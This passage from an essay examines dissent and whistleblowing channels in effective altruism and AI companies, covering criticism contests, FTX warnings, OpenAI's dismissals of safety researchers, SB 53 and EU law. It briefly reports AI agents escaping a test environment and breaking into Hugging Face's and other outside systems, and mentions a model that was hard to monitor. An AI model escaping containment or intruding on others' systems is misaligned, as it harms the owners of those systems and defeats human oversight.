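The same month, an anonymous group of EAs published *Doing EA Better* on the forum. They argued that the movement welcomed shallow criticism, such as a correction to a calculation, much more readily than criticism of its assumptions or its distribution of power. They wanted funders to pay for deep criticism and members to have a growing say in grant decisions.

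Nick Whitaker replied in *The EA Community Does Not Own Its Donors' Money* (2023) that donors had no duty to hand over control. He had a point, because a movement without a membership list has no clear way to decide who should vote, and donors who lost control might stop giving. But his objection applies mainly to letting members vote on grants. A funder could give a critic a written answer or a second reader and still keep full control of its money.

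Scott Alexander had disagreed with the distinction between deep and shallow criticism in a 2022 essay, *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. He thought people often enjoy sweeping attacks on their field because these accuse no one in particular, but get angry at specific criticism of their own work. Both accounts fit some of the evidence. Cremer and Kemp's paper challenged the assumptions of a whole field and also named scholars whom their colleagues wanted to protect, so we can't tell from its reception which feature caused the trouble.

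### How concentrated the money is in 2026

Coefficient directs around $1 billion of the $1.7 billion on Manifund's list for 2026. One measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. That number is about 2.6 for the 2026 list. It was at most about two in 2025, when Coefficient's share was around 70 per cent.

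Funding from the six named funders is therefore as concentrated as if it came from fewer than three funders of equal size. This figure also assumes that the funders decide independently, but a donor who follows Coefficient's advice adds money without adding an independent judgment about where it should go.

The harshest version of the complaint is the title of a November 2026 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*. The title goes too far as a description of all the movement's money, since Coefficient has also given hundreds of millions of dollars to charities that prevent malaria and other diseases in poor countries. The charge is fairer in AI safety, where funders, applicants and referees often come from the same circle. Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because the people who took the risks of advanced AI seriously early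 on are the most likely to be qualified. Outsiders can better judge the charge by checking how often funders back people who dispute their assumptions.

Funders have practical reasons to resist a duty to explain every refusal. Coefficient's staff say that the field has too few grantmakers, and writing explanations would take up more of their time. Donors can also change their minds for reasons that no applicant could rebut. In June 2024 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, announced that the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz would leave several small areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. Those grantees could lose their largest donor without anyone having misjudged them.

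A funder's channel could therefore be narrow. Applicants could point out a factual error and get a written answer within a month. If a current grantee had publicly criticised the funder in the past year, someone from another funder would review any decision to end the grant. The nonprofit Center for Effective Philanthropy already runs confidential surveys of foundations' grantees, and an AI safety funder could publish the results of one. A funder could still turn someone down because of their views, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund openly did in October 2026, but it would have to admit the reason.

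### The 2022 contest for criticism

In June 2022 the EA Forum announced a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. The contest received more than 300 entries by the September deadline. Top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, and to a detailed critique of the cost-effectiveness model used by GiveWell, which recommends charities. Both were careful technical work, and the awards support the view that the movement welcomed corrections to its calculations. The organisers announced the winners weeks before FTX collapsed in November.

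At least one entry came close to identifying the danger. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, published under the name sphor, argued that the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune made it a poor judge of that industry's ethics. The essay did not accuse FTX of stealing customers' money. It didn't win a top prize, and readers paid much more attention to it after FTX collapsed.

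Unlike the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments, the contest's entrants chose their subjects and mostly believed what they wrote. But the judges only had to award prizes, and no board or funder had promised to answer an entry. An accurate warning about Bankman-Fried could have won $20,000 without anyone checking where his money came from. The rules also rewarded arguments that readers could verify, while the people with the most important information had learned it privately and could not easily prove it in a public essay.

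Bankman-Fried's own foundation tried a better design that September. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its estimates of AI risk past thresholds it had published in advance, which would have let outsiders see whether criticism had changed those estimates. FTX collapsed before the contest finished. The contest covered only AI, so it would not have exposed the source of the prize money.

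### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

TIME reported in March 2023 that several EA leaders, including MacAskill, had received warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Colleagues at Alameda Research had confronted him in 2018 over his honesty and his refusal to adopt ordinary business controls. He stayed, and much of the staff left. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, saying he did not want to pre-empt an independent investigation. Effective Ventures later said the law firm it hired had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. Bankman-Fried denied defrauding customers, but a jury convicted him in November 2023.

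The obvious defence is that the fraud is clear only in hindsight. The first complaints could not have concerned FTX's customers, because FTX did not open until 2019. A charity would also have struggled to find a fraud that professional investors with much better access missed. Temasek, the Singapore state investor, spent about eight months examining FTX and lost $275 million, and Sequoia Capital wrote off more than $200 million.

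The complaints were still informative. Suppose that 1 per cent of rich founders are committing serious fraud, and that former partners call 60 per cent of the fraudulent founders dishonest, and 10 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 founders, 60 frauds and 990 others would face such complaints, so an accused founder would have about a 6 per cent chance of being a fraud, up from 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how leaders could reasonably have doubted that Bankman-Fried was a criminal and still have had good reason to act differently.

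A 6 per cent risk would justify asking for an outside audit, keeping grantees from depending on Bankman-Fried's money, and not vouching for his character, but it would not justify a public accusation. Temasek could absorb its loss, which was less than a tenth of one per cent of its portfolio, but many projects funded by the FTX Future Fund could not absorb the loss of their funding. The investors also had less reason than people in the movement to seek out the former Alameda staff, whose complaints had reached the movement through friends and colleagues.

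Nobody was responsible for turning those complaints into a decision. With a formal channel, someone could have taken the former employees' account, asked Bankman-Fried to respond, and required a board to record why it accepted his money on particular terms. The board might still have taken the money, but its members would have had a record to review when a later donation or a new warning arrived.

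### Four tests of a channel

The NRC, the State Department and the 2022 contest all invited disagreement, but they differed in what happened after someone disagreed. Funders usually promise less than any of the three.

| | Deadline | Written answer | Decided by someone else | Count of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, under the 2023 rules | 135 business days, as a goal | Yes, with reasons | Independent panel and appeal, but the office concerned usually decides first | Outcomes of many cases are public |
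| State Department | Usually 60 days | Usually, but it may only restate the policy | No | No |
| 2022 contest | For awarding prizes | No duty to answer | Judges chose winners, not policies | No |
| Refused grant | Set by the funder | No general duty | Rarely | No |

A deadline prevents leaders from waiting until the objector gives up. A written answer gives her something specific to appeal against, and a separate decision-maker doesn't have to admit a mistake of his own. The count of objections and their outcomes is the hardest to fake. If one objection in five deserves a change, the chance that 20 in a row don't is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰), so a record of 20 refusals would be strong evidence that nobody is seriously considering them. After five refusals the chance is still 33 per cent. A single nonprofit might wait decades for 20 objections, but organisations that published a combined count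 could reach that number in about four years.

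## Taking concerns outside an AI company

How well a dissent channel works depends on the people who answer it. An employee of an AI company may report a danger and hear nothing for three months, or get an answer she believes is wrong. She can then drop the matter or take it to someone the company doesn't control. If she takes it outside, the company's promises not to retaliate may no longer cover her, and she has to find out which laws protect her.

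### Where an employee can go

A lawyer is usually the safest first call. Conversations to get legal advice are confidential, and a 2016 US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of law. That protection is much less certain if the danger breaks no law. A lawyer also costs money and can't fix the problem. In a guide for insiders in Europe, Koivula and Koch recommend getting legal advice before disclosing anything, writing a dated timeline, and not removing files improperly, since that can weaken a person's protection.

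Regulators can demand documents, and most whistleblower laws protect people who report to them. However, regulators are slow and often short of staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has one of the best-known whistleblower programmes, received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. AI regulators are newer, and some have no clear power to act on a danger if no rule has been broken.

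An outside evaluator, such as a nonprofit that tests models for the company, may understand a technical warning within minutes. But its access depends on an agreement with the company, it can't compel the company to do anything, and it may lose that access if it uses information the company didn't mean to share. An employee who takes a concern to an evaluator also risks dismissal for breaching confidentiality.

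A journalist can reach the public and Congress within a day and may keep a source's name secret. But going to the press has the least legal protection, and a leaked document can reveal who had access to it. In 2018 Christopher Wylie told reporters how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Katyal notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Wylie risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement and that his account set off several federal inquiries.

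Someone who resigns publicly can explain why she no longer wants to do the work without revealing any secrets. She gives up her salary, often some of her shares, and her ability to see what the company does next, and her former colleagues lose an internal critic.

She can still change her mind after talking to a lawyer, but not after an article is published. Two services are meant for people who are still unsure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, lets insiders anonymously ask a panel of experts questions without disclosing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, stores encrypted accounts of users' concerns and can wait to contact a user until someone else raises a similar concern, which makes it an information escrow for reports of danger as well as misconduct.

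### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what whistleblowers go through. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each.

Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers had clearly suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for three more, so Beri and Baker give a range of 57 to 67 per cent. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Four people, or 13 per cent, sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two were later identified.

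Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation. By the last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. This fits the idea that people go outside after colleagues fail to act.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out. This largely determines some of their figures. A problem that a manager fixes after one conversation rarely makes the news, so the sample includes almost no cases that ended internally, and the share of last reports made externally has to be high. Anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to become famous and so to be included.

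Relying on famous cases could greatly distort the estimated rate of retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger. Managers deal with 900 of the reports, and 10 per cent of those employees suffer retaliation. Managers ignore the other 100 employees, who go public, and 60 per cent of them suffer retaliation. The true rate is 150 in 1,000, or 15 per cent, but a list of famous whistleblowers would show 60 per cent. Such a list can also understate retaliation, because it omits people whose employers frightened them into silence.

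An older survey is less exposed to this problem because most of the people it covered were not famous. In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute reported to the Office of Research Integrity on 68 people who had accused scientists of misconduct. Roughly two-thirds described at least one bad consequence, such as pressure to drop the allegation or a counter-accusation, and about one in ten lost a job. Most said they would report again. The survey counted milder harms than Beri and Baker did, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the similar totals shouldn't be taken to confirm each other. Still, the survey suggests that retaliation isn't confined to cases that make the news.

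Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran published the main meta-analysis in 2005, combining 26 samples with 18,781 people in all. They found that personal traits, the workplace and the kind of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did. A company therefore learns rather little by asking its staff whether they would speak up. They also concluded that features of the workplace, such as supervisors' support for people who report, were probably the best predictors of retaliation. Someone deciding whether to speak can therefore judge her risk better from how her manager treated the last person who complained than from her own good record.

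At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had some moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. An investigator who dismisses reports because their writers are bitter will reject many true ones.

### Equity and silence at OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox reported the terms in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have. The company dropped the threat and released former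 staff from the promise.

A ban on criticizing an AI company suppresses only negative accounts, so an outsider who reads every public account will think too highly of the company.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail.

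OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The letter described no particular danger at any company. Its signatories could answer that the agreements they were protesting kept them from describing one, but readers had no way to check.

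Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, gave a more specific account. He had sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner says the company told him this memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The stated offence was a leak, which Aschenbrenner says was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing sensitive material. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

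### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity within this decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that powerful AI is probably coming whatever the company does, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. On 9 September, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

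Coxon disclosed no secret document, and the leaders of several AI companies had already said for years that the technology might cause human extinction. His post carried weight because he had given something up to write it, and because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him in public. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, called him "correct". Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen within a few years.

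Their posts are some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak bluntly and keep their jobs, but the evidence is limited because both men were repeating a belief that their employer largely shares. An employee publicly saying that Anthropic was breaking its own safety policy would be a harder test.

Dozens of members of Congress responded, most of them Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Others were unconvinced. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four days left in session before the November election.

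Within a week, Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Senate negotiators were discussing a requirement that AI companies show they take reasonable precautions. Coxon may not have prompted these talks, because John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on a bill "for quite a while", and AI agents had broken into outside systems in several incidents that summer. Coxon probably did more to bring new lawmakers into the debate than to change the plans of those already in it. By early December none of these bills had become law.

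Public resignations also attract less attention each time. After several researchers have given up fortunes to deliver warnings, the next may not make the news unless he can point to something that outsiders can check.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team. METR published its report in late August, and about a month later OpenAI dismissed all three employees.

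OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published details.

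The three researchers gave separate accounts and a joint four-page letter. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not finished doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

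In the letter, the three also respond to rumours inside the company, denying that they gave The Information, a technology news site, the material for an article on 1 September about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access, and that staff are now afraid to speak.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether a manager had approved sharing it. The reasons reported for Korbak and Wang come from their own accounts of what the company told them. Most of the missing evidence should exist, because companies normally keep their messages with evaluators and records of IT requests. An independent reviewer could probably check Wang's account in an afternoon.

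The different explanations can support either side. Three separate violations by three people could show a pattern of carelessness, as OpenAI suggests, or the company could have looked for any fault it could find in three people it wanted to remove. Both could be partly true, because managers can enforce a real rule more strictly against critics. To apply Brian Martin's test for double standards, a reviewer would check whether employees who had shared similar material with, say, a cloud supplier, or who had kept access to a mailbox by oversight, also lost their jobs.

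Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dispute with the same difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. When either the stated offence or the objection could be the reason for a firing, outsiders can't tell which it was, and colleagues may draw the more frightening conclusion that the person was fired for objecting.

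### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first American state law written for whistleblowers at companies building the most powerful AI models. Its sponsors were responding partly to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the governor that recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The final act does much more for whistleblowers than for evaluators.

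Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, including California's SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow the safety plans they publish. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". FindLaw's copy of the statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

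The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wide range of people, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. It covers reports of lawbreaking, but not reports of danger that involve no breach of law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

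| | California's SB 53 | EU Directive with the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not law |
| People covered | Employees, with extra rights for those who handle serious safety risks | Almost anyone with a work connection | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only a catastrophic risk, and only if certain staff report it | No | Yes, if substantial and specific |
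| Telling the press | Not protected | Protected after official routes fail, or in an emergency | Not protected |

Some dangers are covered by only some of these laws. For example, an engineer in San Francisco might have good reason to think that a new model will give dangerous medical advice and that about 30 people will die as a result, even though no rule forbids the release. SB 53 would not protect her, because it requires more than 50 deaths from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of danger it lists. In New York, state law would protect her if the danger was substantial and specific, and so would Grassley's bill. Under EU law, she would have to connect the danger to a duty in the AI Act. That is often possible, because the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one can itself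 be a breach. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether this applies to models used only inside a company, as the newest models usually are.

Protection under SB 53's whistleblower section depends on who receives a disclosure as well as its subject. FindLaw's copy of the section covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An evaluator such as METR is none of these, so the section would probably not protect Korbak's messages to METR even if they concerned a catastrophic risk, which nobody has shown. It might protect the same warning if he had also given it to his manager.

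Outside evaluators also risk retaliation. In the invented case, Ruth works for a nonprofit that tests models and knows that a safety report overstates how safe a model is. SB 53's special protections apply to the developer's own employees, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that evaluation providers are not protected from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government inquiry. If the AI company ended its contract with her nonprofit because she reported the problem, she would have little recourse under the act. In Europe, the Directive would treat her as a worker for a contractor or supplier, and could cover her if the safety report hid a breach of EU law.

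SB 53 is stronger on the burden of proof. An employee who sues has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired her regardless, the company loses, although 60 per cent would be enough under the ordinary civil standard. A judge can also order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider whether it would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

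The labour commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation, which is small for a large developer, defined in the act as having more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawsuits by the employee are a better deterrent because she can recover damages and legal fees, but she has to be willing to spend years on one. San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers weakened other parts of the bill late in the process, cutting the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for outside audits.

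Whistleblower protection does little good if nobody acts on the report. LawAI points out that the California attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when no law is broken, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it has had formal powers to investigate and enforce since August, though WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that it prefers to start with technical discussions with the company. The office also runs an encrypted reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and normally to report back within three months.

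Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, someone who reports to an authority can go to the press without losing her legal protection if she gets no appropriate response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. She can go straight to the press if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or that officials are colluding with the company. Member states have implemented these rules differently, so she should check her country's law first. The Directive does not cover a San Francisco engineer whose contract is governed by Californian law.

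Congress could also reduce protection. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft from June would do so for three years. If a federal law displaced SB 53 without including something like Grassley's bill, safety staff in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Whether they did would depend on how the final text treats employment rules.

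### What the companies promise

A company can offer more than the law requires, and its promises are easier to judge if it publishes them. SB 53 requires large developers, at a minimum, to give the relevant staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors each quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

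The leading companies have gone beyond this in different ways. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises the right to go to government agencies. Anthropic made its main commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer and requires a way to take those reports to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, and to let anyone who signs such an agreement reveal that it exists. Google relies mainly on its general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against people who report possible breaches.

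| | Best feature for someone with a safety concern | What she should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A published policy that covers going to government | Who outside management reviews a dismissal that follows a report? |
| Anthropic | A route for reporting breaches of its own safety policy, and limits on silencing agreements | What happens if the policy itself is the problem? |
| Google | A single code that covers the whole company | Does a danger count if it breaks no rule in the code? |

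Anthropic's promise about silencing agreements is the most useful to outsiders, because a former employee can expose a breach by describing what she was asked to sign. A ban on retaliation is harder to check. OpenAI had published its policy long before it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and each side still says it acted properly. A company could make such a ban testable by having someone who reports to the board review any dismissal within a year of a safety report, and by publishing the number of reviews and reversals.

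### Agreeing in advance what an evaluator may see

The dispute over METR concerns an employee whose job was to share information. A good liaison answers dozens of questions a week, and has to judge each time whether an answer is too sensitive. A company has good reasons to set limits, since details of an attack could help the next attacker and logs may contain customers' data. But if it sets them vaguely, it can later call almost any helpful answer a breach. Before the first meeting, the company and the evaluator should put the following in writing:

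- **Categories of material.** The agreement should say which logs, test results and internal messages the liaison can share freely, which need approval and which are off limits, with examples of each.
- **Approval.** It should name the person who approves requests and a deadline of perhaps two working days. If the deadline passes, the request goes to someone more senior, so that nobody can block an inquiry by not replying.
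- **Personal opinions.** The liaison should know whether she may tell the evaluator that she disagrees with the company's account. If she can't, the evaluator should know that too, and should be able to interview other staff without a manager present.
- **Records.** Both sides should keep the same list of what changed hands, when, and who approved it.
- **Publication.** The company may need time to remove secrets from a report, but the evaluator should be able to say how much it removed and whether the cuts affect the conclusions.
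- **Warnings to government.** No confidentiality clause should stop the evaluator or the liaison from reporting a danger to a public authority.
- **Suspected breaches.** Someone outside the liaison's chain of command should compare the accusation with the shared records, hear her reply and give written reasons before the company dismisses her. The company can suspend her access in the meantime if the risk is serious.

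These rules would slow some conversations, and evaluators often learn most from unplanned remarks. A long list of categories that anyone can share without asking would reduce this problem. The rules would also protect the company. If a liaison sent METR something she had been told to keep back, OpenAI could show an outside reviewer the entry in the records, or that there was none, without publishing the secret.
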